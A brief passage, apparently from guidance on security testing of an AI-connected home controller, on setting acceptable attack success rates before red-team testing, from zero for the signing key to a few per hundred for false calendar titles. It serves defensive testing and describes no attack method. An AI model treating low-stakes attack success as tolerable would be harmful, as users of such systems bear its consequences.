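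The Singapore guidance on least privilege sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so the operator has to choose one before testing begins. A single successful attack on the signing key from the home controller should count as a failure, while the developer might accept a few successes per hundred attempts to put a false title on a calendar entry.
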